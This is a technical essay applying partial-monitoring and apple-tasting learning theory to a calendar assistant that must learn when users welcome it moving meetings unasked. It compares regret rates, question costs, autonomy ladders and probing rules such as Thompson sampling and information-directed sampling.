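Some users dislike an unrequested move but neither complain nor put the meeting back. If a user never shows displeasure or pleasure, the row for moving in the feedback matrix becomes (nothing, nothing). The losses stay the same, but the assistant can no longer estimate the difference of −1 or 4 from anything it sees, so the game is hopeless. Lattimore and Szepesvári use a version with two equal losses as their standard example of a hopeless game.

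The size of the unavoidable loss follows from comparing two users, one who would welcome every move and one who would welcome none. Neither reacts, so the assistant must treat them alike. If it moves a fraction f of the meetings on average, it loses 1 − f units per clash with the first user and 4f with the second, while the best fixed rule for each loses nothing. These losses are equal at f = 0.2, where both are 0.8 units, and any other f makes one of them larger. Every rule therefore has a regret of at least 0.8 units per clash for at least one of these users.

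Many real users object only sometimes, and this can be just as bad. Suppose the assistant moves 100 meetings and gets 6 objections. If the user objects to every unwelcome move, the welcome rate is about 0.94 and the assistant should go on moving meetings. If the user objects to only one in four unwelcome moves, about 24 moves were unwelcome, so the welcome rate is about 0.76 and the assistant should stop. Moving more meetings wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because an unwelcome move the user silently tolerates looks the same as a welcome one. The assistant could correct for this if its developers knew from another source how often users keep quiet about unwelcome moves.

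This failure differs from the one that keeps the cautious assistant stuck. A better learning rule is enough if users react, but if they never react, the assistant needs another source of information, whatever rule it uses.

### The price at which asking pays

A simple way for the assistant to get feedback is to ask. Suppose it asks "Shall I move this meeting?" and the user answers honestly. The assistant then does what the user wants, so neither overreach nor underreach can happen, but the interruption causes a loss of c_q units. Asking is itself a small act of initiative, because the user did not request the question. In the matrices, it is a third action with a loss of c_q in both columns and feedback of "yes" or "no". The 2011 paper *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* describes the same structure for an email filter that can ask its user whether a message is spam.

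The expected loss from asking is c_q at every welcome rate. Without the question, the assistant's best choice loses p × c_u below the threshold and (1 − p) × c_o above it. This loss is greatest at the threshold itself, where p = c_o / (c_o + c_u), and there it equals

c_o c_u / (c_o + c_u).

With losses of 4 and 1, that is 0.8 units. If the loss from asking, c_q, is higher than this, asking is never the best single action for any user. The loss per clash that no rule could avoid with silent users is also 0.8. An assistant that asks every time never loses more than c_q per clash, so if c_q is below 0.8, always asking gives a better guarantee than the best possible guess.

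The limit is never higher than c_u, because holding back caps the loss at that amount. If overreach lost the user 40 units instead of 4, the limit would rise only from 0.8 to about 0.98. The limit is more sensitive to the loss from underreach. For the user about to board a plane, who loses 4 units from an unresolved clash, a question is worth up to 2 units.

Asking can still provide useful information when its loss is more than 0.8 units. Suppose that users never react to moves and that asking has a loss of 1 unit. Moving and holding back are still neighbours, and only asking reveals the difference between them. Asking is worse than either on their border, where its loss is 1 unit and theirs is 0.8. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable, and its regret is of order T^(2/3).

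The rate is worse than √T because each question loses at least 0.2 units more than the better of the other two actions, even when the user's welcome rate is very close to the threshold and the assistant needs many answers. If the assistant asks m questions, the extra loss from asking is proportional to m. The remaining error in its estimate is of order 1/√m, so a wrong choice at the other clashes can add a loss of up to about T/√m. The total is smallest when the two losses are of similar size, which happens when m is of order T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a similar case, the *revealing action* problem, where the learner can get full feedback by taking an action that always loses 1 unit.

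If asking loses less than 0.8 units, it is the best action for users whose p falls in a middle band. Asking beats holding back when c_q < p × c_u, which means p > c_q / c_u. It beats acting without asking when c_q < (1 − p) × c_o, which means p < 1 − c_q / c_o. At a loss of 0.4 units, the band runs from 0.4 / 1 = 0.4 to 1 − 0.4 / 4 = 0.9.

| Welcome rate | Expected loss: hold back | Expected loss: ask | Expected loss: move | Best action |
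|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | Hold back |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Move |

Holding back and moving are no longer neighbours, because the band for asking lies between their cells. The assistant now has to compare holding back with asking near 0.4, and asking with moving near 0.9. Both comparisons include asking, which reveals everything, so the game is locally observable and the rate returns to √T even though users never react to moves. Near each border, asking is hardly worse than the alternative, so the assistant again loses little by gathering information when it needs a lot of it.

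In Lattimore and Szepesvári's spam game, both kinds of mistake incur a loss of 1, and the regret rate changes when the loss for requesting a label exceeds 1/2. The formula gives the same threshold, since 1 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the rate is still √T. If requesting a label incurs no loss, the game is trivial because the learner can always ask.

| Variant of the calendar game | What moving reveals | Observability | Worst-case regret |
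|---|---|---|---|
| Users react to moves; no question | The user's reaction | Local | Order √T |
| Users never react; no question | Nothing | Neither | Proportional to T |
| Users never react; a question costs more than 0.8 | Nothing | Global only | Order T^(2/3) |
| Users never react; a question costs 0.4 | Nothing | Local | Order √T |

### What a cheap question does for a cautious assistant

If users do react to moves, adding a question leaves the rate at √T, but it can keep an assistant from holding back for good. The Beta(3, 1) assistant expects to lose 0.75 units by holding back but only 0.4 by asking, so it asks, even though it gives no weight to what it might learn. If the user is the one who welcomes 95% of moves, there is a 70% chance that the first seven answers are all "yes". Those answers would raise the estimate to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the assistant would start moving meetings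 without asking. It loses 2.8 units by asking the seven questions, compared with 750 units over 1,000 clashes when it can't ask. If one of the early answers is "no", it keeps asking for longer.

The loop still exists, but it starts at a lower estimate. An assistant that starts with an estimate of 0.33 expects to lose less by holding back than by asking, so it holds back without asking and learns nothing. The Beta(3, 1) assistant would enter the loop only if this user's answers pulled its estimate below 0.4, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000.

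Some developers might allow an assistant to ask but never to move a meeting without permission. The assistant could then only ask or hold back, and asking would be better when the welcome rate is above 0.4. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a similar problem, a version of apple tasting in which tasting an apple incurs a fixed loss. The assistant's problem is also an easy game, because asking reveals the difference in loss between asking and holding back. But the assistant can't avoid a loss of 0.4 units per clash, even with a user who welcomes every move.

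Being able to ask at a small loss doesn't help if the learning rule never asks. *Thompson sampling*, a popular rule for bandit problems, picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the learner's current beliefs. Lattimore and Szepesvári show how this can fail in the spam game. In calendar terms, suppose the assistant believes that the user either welcomes every move or welcomes none, with equal probability, and that the user never reacts. Asking is not the best action in either case, so the assistant chooses between moving and holding back at random, learns nothing, and does the same at the next clash. Its average loss is 0.5 units per clash if the user welcomes moves and 2 units if not. Asking once, at a loss of 0.4 units, would have shown it what to do from then on. Kirschner and colleagues add that *optimism*, which favours actions that might turn out to be very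 good, also fails in some partial monitoring games. Both rules choose actions for how good they might be, so they can miss an action that is worth taking only for its information.

### One user and a few hundred clashes

The four rates describe what happens as T grows without limit. A user with two clashes a week takes about three years to reach T = 300, and at that scale the rates leave out much of what matters to the user.

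These rates leave out their constant factors. At 300 clashes, √T is about 17 and T^(2/3) is about 45, so a constant three times as large in the easy game would reverse the order. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe these constants as poorly understood. Their own general bound for easy games with no redundant actions is about 20√T for two actions and two outcomes, if losses lie between 0 and 1. Regret on that scale can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative below about 400 clashes. The bandit bound is tighter, at 10√T units, or about 173 for 300 clashes. But an assistant that always held back with a user whose welcome rate was 0.85 would have a regret of only 0.25 units per clash, or 75 units over 300 clashes. Its regret grows linearly, yet stays below the bandit bound until 1,600 clashes.

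The rates also don't depend on how clear each observation is. In an example from Di Gennaro and colleagues, each observation mixes the loss of the chosen action with an average over all the actions. The game remains locally observable however small the chosen action's share is, but as that share shrinks, the learner needs more observations to learn the same amount. Similarly, if a user's reactions are hard to interpret, the game might stay in the easy class but take much longer to learn.

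Worst-case results describe the user who is hardest for the rule, but an assistant has one particular user, who may be easier. Bartók and colleagues find that their algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T in easy games where outcome probabilities stay fixed. It also does better than the worst case in some hard games, without knowing in advance that the opponent is easy. When questions are a heavy burden and users are silent, the easy cases would be those with a welcome rate well away from 0.8. All of these figures apply when every clash is the same kind of situation, and the difficulty changes if the user wants different things in different situations.

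A bound on expected regret also averages over lucky and unlucky users. Suppose that, among users who welcome 95% of moves, a rule worked perfectly for 95% but stopped at once for the other 5%. Each unlucky user would lose 225 units over 300 clashes. The expected regret would be only about 11 units, far below the bandit bound of 173, even though one in twenty of these users would never get the help.

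Regret can also hide an improvement. It grows at the same rate in the basic game and in the game where the assistant can ask a question for a small loss, but it is measured against a different best action in each. For a user with a welcome rate of 0.8, the best fixed action in the basic game loses 0.8 units per clash, or 240 over 300 clashes. If asking loses 0.4 units, the best fixed action is to ask at every clash, which loses 120 in total.

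The jump from √T to T^(2/3) at a question penalty of 0.8 has no noticeable effect over a few hundred clashes. Raising the penalty from 0.79 to 0.81 moves the silent-user game from the easy class to the hard one, but even an assistant that asked at all 300 clashes would lose only 6 more units.

An assistant may still have reason to ask when each question adds more than 0.8 units of loss. Suppose that users never react to moves, that each question adds 1 unit of loss, and that the Beta(3, 1) assistant asks at the first ten clashes and then follows its estimate for the other 290. If it gets nine or ten "yes" answers, its estimate passes 0.8 and it starts moving meetings. The user who welcomes 95% of moves has a 91% chance of giving that many. For this user, the expected loss over all 300 clashes is about 87 units, compared with 285 if the assistant always holds back. If the user welcomes only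 30% of moves, the ten questions raise the expected loss from 90 units to about 97.

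## How difficulty depends on the pattern of a user's tolerance

A single welcome rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of clashes. A user might be glad to have team meetings moved but want client meetings left alone, so the assistant has to learn a rule that covers many kinds of situations. How hard this is depends on which rules the assistant considers possible.

Suppose for now that a user either always welcomes initiative in a given kind of situation or never does. If the only two kinds are moving client meetings and moving team meetings, there are four possible tolerance patterns: the user welcomes both, neither, only client meeting moves, or only team meeting moves. Learning theorists call the list of patterns that a learner considers possible a *hypothesis class*. The assistant has less to learn when this list is shorter. If developers knew that everyone who welcomes moves of client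 meetings also welcomes moves of team meetings, they could remove "only client meeting moves" from the list. The assistant could then learn from one welcome move of a client meeting that the user welcomes both kinds.

The theory counts every mistake as 1, whether it is an overreach or an underreach. In the running example, the user's loss is between one and four times the number of mistakes, so it grows at the same rate.

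### Counting mistakes with a tree

Nick Littlestone, one of the inventors of apple tasting, worked out in 1987 how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make under full feedback. His method uses a tree. Each branching point is a kind of situation, and the two branches are the user's possible reactions. For the list of four patterns, the tree is:

```
client meeting
├── unwelcome: team meeting
│   ├── unwelcome: (neither kind)
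│   └── welcome:   (team meetings only)
└── welcome: team meeting
    ├── unwelcome: (client meetings only)
    └── welcome:   (both kinds)
```

Every path through this tree matches a pattern on the list, so whatever the assistant predicts at a branching point, the opposite reaction is still possible. An adversary could make the assistant wrong twice, once about client meetings and once about team meetings. The *Littlestone dimension*, L, is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path matches some pattern on the list. Here L is 2. Littlestone proved that L is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, if it gets full feedback and the user is consistent.

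Suppose instead that the user welcomes moves of exactly one kind of meeting, and the assistant doesn't know which. L is then 1, however many kinds there are. Once the user has welcomed a move, only one pattern remains, so no complete tree can have a second level. Under full feedback, an assistant could hold back until it saw the first "welcome". Holding back that time would be its only mistake.

Under one-sided feedback, this strategy fails because the assistant never sees the "welcome" it missed. Raman and colleagues use a lopsided tree to capture the difference. They cut each path short once it contains a set number of "welcome" branches, which they call the *width*. For a user who welcomes moves of exactly one of three kinds of meeting, a tree of width 1 is:

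```
client meeting
├── welcome:   (client meetings only)
└── unwelcome: team meeting
    ├── welcome:   (team meetings only)
    └── unwelcome: (one-to-ones only)
```

This tree has a depth of 2 with three kinds of meeting, 9 with ten kinds, and no limit with an unlimited number of kinds. A tree of width 2 can't go deeper than one level here, because a deeper one would need a user who welcomes two kinds. The *effective width* of a list is the smallest width at which the depth has a limit, so it is 2 for a user who welcomes one of an unlimited number of kinds.

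Raman and colleagues show that, under full feedback, a learner can always keep its overreaches below a fixed limit if it accepts a number of underreaches equal to the effective width minus one. If the effective width is 1, the assistant needs no underreaches. It can act whenever any pattern still on its list would make the move welcome, and cross off the patterns that each refusal rules out. Each refusal shortens the deepest possible tree of width 1 by at least one level, so the number of refusals can't exceed that tree's original depth.

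If the effective width is 2, the assistant may have to risk one underreach. With full feedback it would notice the mistake and make it only once, but when feedback is one-sided, the assistant can repeat the mistake many times before finding out.

### Three rates and two opposite users

For consistent users, the effective width determines how the expected number of mistakes grows with the number of clashes. T. Raman and colleagues prove that only three growth rates are possible.

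| Effective width | Mistakes, one-sided feedback | Mistakes, full feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | Constant | The user welcomes every kind but one |
| 2 or more, but finite | Order √T | Constant | The user welcomes one kind out of an unlimited number |
| Infinite | Proportional to T | Proportional to T | The user has a limit that could lie anywhere on a continuous scale |

The middle row is where one-sided feedback makes learning harder. The user there welcomes only one kind of initiative, and the assistant doesn't know which. Whenever it holds back, it may be missing that kind. It also learns little from a refusal, which rules out only one kind.

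*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) uses an example to show where the √T comes from. Suppose there are 400 clashes, 20 each of 20 kinds, and the user welcomes moves of at most one kind. If the assistant tries every kind once, it may overreach 20 times. If it never tries the kind the user welcomes, it underreaches 20 times. The paper proves that for every learning rule, there is a user of this type with whom the assistant makes at least 13 mistakes on average, even if it can choose the order in which it handles the clashes.

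With losses of 4 and 1, the awkward case has fewer kinds of clash, each occurring more often. If there are 10 kinds and each occurs 40 times, trying every kind and always holding back could each lose 40 units.

The opposite user welcomes initiative everywhere except in one unknown kind of situation. L is again 1, but the assistant can move every meeting and lose nothing as long as the user welcomes the moves. When the user refuses one, the assistant knows the whole pattern and makes no further mistakes. It therefore overreaches at most once, at a loss of 4 units, however many kinds of situation there are.

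The assistant can make only one kind of mistake with the user who welcomes all but one kind of initiative, and making it once reveals the user's whole pattern of tolerance. With the user who welcomes only one kind, it learns almost nothing from most mistakes, and the only single observation that would reveal the whole pattern is a welcome move it may never try. This is a more structured form of the loop behind the hot stove effect. A cautious assistant will do especially badly with users who want little initiative but value it in one place.

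The effective width can be infinite even for a simple rule. Suppose a user accepts any move that shifts the meeting by no more than some limit, which could be any number of hours. An adversary can always choose a shift between the longest one the user is known to accept and the shortest one they are known to refuse, so the assistant has to guess every time, even with full feedback. In practice, developers could round the limit to the nearest quarter of an hour. A four-hour range then has 16 steps, and L is only 4.

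### When a constant is still large

Rounding works because it makes the list of patterns finite, and every finite list has an effective width of 1. The expected number of mistakes then has a fixed limit, however long the assistant works for the user. Any real assistant could use a finite list, so the √T rate might seem to have no practical importance.

But the limit can be too high to be useful. If there are d kinds of situation and a user might welcome initiative in any combination of them, the list has 2^d patterns and the limit is d mistakes. With 20 kinds, the assistant might have to make a mistake about each one. If a user welcomes initiative in exactly one of 1,000 kinds, an assistant that tries everything could overreach up to 999 times before learning the pattern, but it would see only about 300 clashes in three years.

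Raman and colleagues give a more useful bound for such cases. For any width w, the learner can keep its expected number of mistakes to at most the depth of the deepest tree of that width plus 2√((w − 1)T), and it can choose the width that gives the smallest total. For one kind in 1,000 and T = 300 clashes, a width of 1 gives a bound of 999, while a width of 2 gives 1 + 2√300, or about 36. Even if a user has a finite number of possible patterns, they can therefore look like the harder, unlimited case for as long as the assistant works for them.

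Developers can reduce the difficulty by shortening the list of possible patterns, for instance by treating all meetings with outside guests as one kind. But if the user distinguishes between those meetings, no pattern on the list is correct, and the bounds for consistent users no longer apply.

### Users whose reactions vary

Even with the right list, a user may refuse a move they would normally welcome, perhaps because they are having a bad day. The theory handles both a wrong list and inconsistent answers by measuring regret against the best pattern on the list, which may be wrong some of the time.

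For users like this, Raman and colleagues show that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where log is the natural logarithm. For L = 1 and 300 clashes, this is between about 6 and 124 mistakes. With the same number of clashes, the upper bound exceeds 300 mistakes once L reaches 6, so it is uninformative.

The effective width doesn't appear in these bounds. The user who welcomes one kind and the user who welcomes all but one both have L = 1, so they have the same range. The lower bound also holds under full feedback, so in the worst case inconsistent reactions cause most of the difficulty, and one-sided feedback adds at most a factor that grows with the square root of log T.

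This worst case allows any number of inconsistent reactions, but most users are probably more consistent. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) studies users who depart from their pattern at most k times. If the effective width is 1, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to k, so the user with one exception remains easy to learn. The assistant keeps a pattern on its list until the user has refused more than k moves that would be welcome under that pattern.

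If the effective width is 2 or more, a few mistaken refusals can do much more harm. Suppose 400 clashes come in 10 blocks of 40, with a different kind in each block. The user may depart from their pattern up to four times, and refuses every move the assistant makes. If the assistant tries a kind fewer than four times, those refusals could all have been mistaken, and the user might have welcomed the other moves in that block. All 40 of the assistant's decisions would then be wrong. If it tries each kind at least four times, it may overreach 40 times in total.

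Chase and Mehalel apply this argument to deterministic rules, whose choices an adversary can predict. The number of mistakes these rules make grows at least as fast as √(kT). A rule that chooses at random when to test can do better, making on the order of k + √T mistakes, up to logarithmic factors.

### A ladder of initiative

So far the assistant has either moved the meeting or held back, but initiative also comes in degrees. The assistant could suggest a new time, draft the message that proposes it, move the meeting and tell the user, or move it without telling them. If these options can be ranked from least to most initiative, a user's tolerance may have a *cut-off*, meaning that they welcome every level up to a certain point and none above it.

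A cut-off makes each reaction more informative. If the user accepts a draft, the assistant can infer that suggestions are welcome too, and if the user refuses one, it can infer that moving the meeting would also be unwelcome. But acceptance doesn't show whether the user would welcome more initiative. The user may be pleased with the draft and still wish the assistant had just moved the meeting, so underreach can stay hidden even when the assistant is active.

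Suppose the ladder has eight levels. There are then nine possible cut-offs, including one for a user who welcomes no level at all. The assistant can climb one level at a time until the user refuses, which means it overreaches at most once but may need eight attempts. It can also use *binary search*, starting at level 4 and roughly halving the remaining range after each reaction. This takes at most four attempts, but the user may refuse up to three of them.

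To compare the two methods, suppose that each refused attempt loses 4 units and each attempt below the user's cut-off loses 1 unit.

| Highest welcome level | Climbing: refusals | Climbing: total loss | Binary search: refusals | Binary search: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Climbing works better for users who want little initiative, and binary search works better for those who want a lot. If all nine cut-offs are equally likely, both methods lose about 6.7 units on average. Climbing does better if an overreach is more than four times as bad as an underreach. It probably has another advantage in practice, because binary search can overshoot by several levels, and an unwelcome silent move is likely to do more harm than an unwelcome suggestion.

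Climbing needs so few refusals because the assistant chooses which level to try next. If circumstances set the level, and the levels came up in order from 8 down, an assistant that acted whenever the move might be welcome could be refused eight times. Devale and colleagues study learners that see all the cases in advance and choose their order. For cut-offs on a continuous scale, this freedom reduces mistakes from proportional to T to a constant. It helps much less with the user who welcomes only one unknown kind, where mistakes still grow roughly as √T. A calendar assistant can usually choose how far to go in dealing with a clash between meetings, though not which meetings clash.

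### One mistaken refusal

The climb can stop too early if the user's reactions vary. Suppose a user would welcome everything up to level 6 but refuses the assistant's first attempt at level 3 because they are in a hurry. The assistant concludes that the cut-off is 2 and stays there. The user accepts every later attempt at level 2, as would a user whose cut-off really was 2, so the assistant observes nothing that could correct its mistake. At a loss of 1 unit per clash, this user loses almost 300 units over 300 clashes.

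If users refuse a welcome step 5% of the time, the chance of at least one such refusal on the way up to level 6 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Raising initiative in small steps reduces overreach, but it also gives the user more chances to stop the assistant by accident. Failing to object to an unwelcome step is easier to correct, because the assistant will repeat the step and the user can object the next time.

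The assistant could try each refused level once more and stop only after a second refusal. If mistaken refusals are independent, the chance of stopping too early falls from 26% to about 1.5%. The extra attempt usually loses 4 units when the assistant reaches the true cut-off, which is small compared with a loss of almost 300. But the refusals may not be independent, since a user who is busy this week might refuse both attempts.

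### Whether tolerance follows the ladder

All of this assumes that a user who accepts one level of initiative also accepts every level below it. Frameworks for AI agents often arrange autonomy in levels, but this does not show that users' tolerance follows the same order. For example, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from most involved to least: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user directs the work and the agent helps. At the highest, the agent does everything and the user can only watch or switch it off.

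A user's tolerance may not fall steadily as an agent takes more initiative. In Feng and colleagues' framework, user and agent communicate most often at the second level, where they work as collaborators. A busy user might find that tiresome and prefer an agent at the fourth level, which contacts them only when it needs an approval or can't continue alone. Feng and colleagues recommend the fourth level for work with many low-stakes decisions, and the first for high-stakes work that requires expertise. The same person might therefore want different levels for a team lunch and a board meeting.

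Suppose a calendar user dislikes suggestions because each one interrupts them, but would be happy for the assistant to move meetings and report it afterwards. An assistant that starts at the lowest level of initiative and works up begins with a suggestion. When the user refuses, the assistant concludes that all initiative is unwelcome and never tries the level this user wanted. Binary search might find that level, but it could also go wrong, because it too assumes that a user who rejects one level will reject every higher one.

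If the user welcomes only one of the eight levels, and it could be any of them, the ladder doesn't help and the assistant may need seven refusals to find the right one. If the user could welcome any combination of levels, the assistant may make up to eight mistakes. These numbers are small enough that an assistant learning only one ladder could do without the assumption. But without it, learning separate preferences for each of 20 kinds of meeting could take up to 160 mistakes.

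The problem is different at the top of the ladder, where the user may not notice an action the assistant takes silently and so may not object to it. At the fifth level in Feng and colleagues' framework, users can read the agent's activity logs but can't give it feedback. An assistant that reaches this level could take the lack of refusals as permission to stay there.

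## Learning rules that keep testing

An assistant that always follows its estimate gets stuck. To avoid this, it needs a learning rule under which it moves some meetings while the estimate is still below the action threshold. The simplest such rule picks these meetings at random.

### Probing at random

Helmbold and colleagues found a way to convert an ordinary learner, designed for full feedback, into one that works with one-sided feedback. The assistant runs the ordinary learner in the background and gets its verdict at every clash. If the verdict is "act", the assistant moves the meeting and passes the user's reaction back to the learner. If the verdict is "hold back", the assistant usually holds back, but with a small probability q it moves the meeting anyway as a probe. If the user welcomes the probe, the verdict was wrong, and the learner corrects itself. When the assistant holds back,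 the learner gets no feedback and stays unchanged.

The choice of q trades off two kinds of loss. Over T clashes, the assistant makes at most Tq probes on average, and in the worst case they are all unwelcome. Against this, suppose that the ordinary learner, with full feedback and a consistent user, would give at most M wrong "hold back" verdicts before it had learned the user's pattern. Each time it gives such a verdict, the assistant discovers the mistake with probability q, so on average it takes 1/q wrong verdicts to discover one. After M discoveries there are no more mistakes of this kind to make, so the assistant misses at most about M/q welcome moves. The total is

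Tq + M/q.

The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, at q = √(M/T), where it is 2√(TM). The learner's wrong "act" verdicts add to this total, but the assistant finds out about those at once.

With 1,000 clashes and M = 10, the best probe rate is √(10/1,000) = 0.1. The assistant then makes up to 100 unwelcome probes and misses up to 100 welcome moves, for a total of up to 200 mistakes. This rate is best if both mistakes are equally bad. If an unwelcome probe loses 4 units and a missed welcome move loses 1, the total loss becomes 4Tq + M/q, and the best rate falls to √(10/4,000) = 0.05. The probes then lose up to 4 × 50 = 200 units and the missed moves up to 10/0.05 = 200, for a total of up to 400.

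The formula requires T and M in advance, but rough guesses are enough. Setting q at 0.1 or 0.025 instead of 0.05 raises the total only from 400 to 500 units.

In the hard cases, no other rule can improve on √(TM) by more than a constant factor. Raman and colleagues report that Helmbold and colleagues also proved a lower bound. By this bound, if every ordinary learner must make either at least 10 wrong "hold back" verdicts or at least 50 wrong "act" verdicts, then for every rule that learns from one-sided feedback, there is some user with whom it makes at least 25 mistakes on average over 1,000 clashes.

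Random probes can lead the Beta(3, 1) assistant to start acting, which it otherwise never does. At a probe rate of 0.05, it makes two probes in the first 40 clashes on average. If the user welcomes 95% of moves, there is a 90% chance that both probes are welcome, which raises the estimate above 0.8. Holding back at the other 38 clashes loses about 29 units compared with moving the meeting each time.

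The guarantee is less impressive over the 300 clashes that a user might have in three years. With M = 10, the bound is about 219 units, while an assistant that always held back could lose at most 300. With M = 1, as for the user who welcomes only one kind of initiative, the best rate is about 0.03 and the bound is about 69 units. Random probes also never stop, so a user who dislikes every move still gets one in 5% of clashes, or 15 in 300, however often they have refused.

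The conversion assumes a consistent user. For users whose reactions vary, Raman and colleagues use the EXP4.AT algorithm, which has random probes built in. It keeps a weight for each of N possible patterns of tolerance and acts with a probability equal to the total weight of the patterns that call for acting. This probability is adjusted so that it never falls below a minimum, η = √(ln N / 2T). With ten kinds of meeting and any combination possible, N is 1,024, so over 300 clashes (T = 300) the assistant has at least an 11% chance of moving the meeting in each clash.

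After each move, EXP4.AT reduces the weights of the patterns that predicted the wrong reaction, and it reduces them more if the move was unlikely. When nearly all the weight is on patterns that favor holding back, the assistant acts with a probability close to η, and one welcome probe cuts the weight of each of those patterns by about 63%. A few welcome probes are therefore enough to undo strong confidence in holding back. The drawback is again a loose bound at this scale, which allows about 137 more mistakes than the best pattern on the list makes.

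### Testing on a schedule

Users may find it hard to accept an assistant that oversteps at random. If a user asks why it moved this meeting but not last week's, the true explanation is that a random number came out differently. For a long time, learning theorists didn't know whether a learning rule could work without randomness. Until 2024, nearly every known method for apple tasting was randomised, except those for a few very simple learning tasks.

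Chase and Mehalel showed that, for consistent users, a deterministic rule can learn any list of patterns that a randomised rule can learn, as Raman and colleagues had conjectured. The deterministic rule makes at most on the order of √(LT log T) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and for some lists no deterministic rule can do better. The best randomised rules avoid the factor of √(log T), which is about 2.4 at 400 clashes, ignoring constants.

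The assistant can test on a schedule instead of at random. Suppose there are 400 clashes and any number of kinds of meeting, and the user welcomes moves of at most one kind. The assistant leaves each kind alone until its 40th appearance, then tests it once. At most ten kinds can appear 40 times, so the tests lose at most 10 × 4 = 40 units. If one kind is welcome, the assistant misses it at most 39 times before the test, so the total loss is never more than 79 units. Random probing at its best rate for this case, q = 1/40, can lose up to 80 units on average, while the schedule's limit of 79 holds every time.

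The assistant still has to overstep, but a person can now check the reason for each overstep. The developers can replay the log and get the same decisions, and the assistant can tell the user that it tried this action because it had left 39 similar meetings alone. The developers can also reschedule tests that would come at bad moments, as long as the tests still take place.

Besides the extra factor, a deterministic schedule is more vulnerable to mistaken refusals. It also lacks the known probabilities that let developers use random probes to measure missed help.

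### Optimism, Thompson sampling and information

Both methods ignore much of what the assistant knows. A random probe is as likely at a clash that resembles fifty past refusals as at one unlike anything the assistant has seen. This may explain why the method of Helmbold and colleagues did worse at spam filtering than a simple greedy learner, which always follows its current estimate. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports this result, which Sculley found in 2007.

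Other rules have the assistant test mainly when it is still uncertain. An *optimistic* rule computes a range of plausible values for the welcome rate and acts if any value in the range is above the threshold. Suppose the user has welcomed 60% of ten meeting moves. The typical error in that figure is about 0.15. If the range extends two typical errors above the figure, its upper end is about 0.91, which is above the threshold, so the assistant moves the next meeting. If the user has welcomed 60% of 40 moves, the upper end is only about 0.75, and the assistant holds back because the whole range is now below the threshold.

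Under Thompson sampling, the assistant acts with a probability equal to its current belief that acting is the better choice. For the Beta(3, 1) assistant, this probability is 49% at the first clash and 18% after a refusal. The probes become rarer as the evidence against them grows, but their probability never reaches zero.

*Information-directed sampling* computes two quantities for each choice: its expected regret under current beliefs and how much its outcome would teach the assistant. The standard version chooses the probability of acting that minimises the square of the expected regret divided by the expected information. Holding back yields no information, and Grant and Leslie show that in apple tasting this leads to a short formula. If R_act and R_hold are the two expected regrets and acting looks worse, the probability of acting is

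R_hold / (R_act − R_hold),

or 1 if the fraction is larger than 1. For the Beta(3, 1) assistant, R_act is 0.512 and R_hold is 0.262. Their difference is only 0.25, so the fraction exceeds 1 and the assistant moves the meeting. After a refusal, R_act is 1.065 and R_hold is 0.065, and the probability falls to 6.5%.

The following are the probabilities that the assistant that starts with Beta(3, 1) moves a meeting after a run of refusals. The optimistic rule here uses the 95th percentile of the assistant's belief about the welcome rate.

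| Rule | No refusals yet | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the estimate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random probes, q = 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Optimism, fixed 5% limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 49% | 18% | 6% | 1.7% |
| Information-directed sampling | 100% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

If a user refused every move, random probing would make about 15 unwelcome moves in 300 clashes, while Thompson sampling would make only four or five. The optimistic rule would make three and then stop for good, so it would again get no feedback on whether moves are welcome. Standard optimistic rules avoid this by slowly widening the range, so that the assistant eventually tries again.

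Thompson sampling depends heavily on the assistant's initial belief. If that belief is Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 0.5 and the confidence of 20 observations, the assistant has only a 0.16% chance of acting. At two clashes a week, the first probe would take about six years on average. The rule has not strictly stopped testing, but the user would hardly notice the difference. With random probing at 5%, the first probe would take about ten weeks on average.

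### How the aimed rules did in simulations

Grant and Leslie compared these rules in simulated apple tasting problems, with 50 runs of each. A logistic model linked each item's features to its class, with a weight for each feature that the learner didn't know. For a calendar, features might include the number of people in the meeting or whether any of them work elsewhere. A reaction to one move then changes the estimate for every clash that shares a feature with it.

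One problem had five features, 500 rounds and losses that put the action threshold at about 0.74, close to the calendar's 0.8. Another had 20 features and 1,000 rounds. In both, information-directed sampling had the lowest regret. Thompson sampling also learned to choose well, but more slowly. The optimistic rule was much worse, and its regret seemed to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It correctly classified every item in class 1, but only 74% of the items it assigned to that class belonged there in the smaller problem, and 53% in the larger one. For Thompson sampling, the figures were 93% and 89%.

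The optimistic rule did badly because its range of plausible weights was still so wide after several hundred rounds that it acted almost every time. Its regret bound grows at the ideal rate of √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, but it also grows with the square of the number of features. Thompson sampling's bound grows only with the square root of that number. An optimistic calendar assistant with 20 features might therefore overreach for the whole three years as it tries to learn.

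Information-directed sampling can also probe too much. Its standard formula includes the two regrets but not how much information a probe would give, so the assistant probes just as often when it would learn almost nothing from the user's reaction. In a third problem, Grant and Leslie placed every item close to the threshold, where observations give little information. The standard version kept choosing the informative action and had noticeably higher regret than Thompson sampling.

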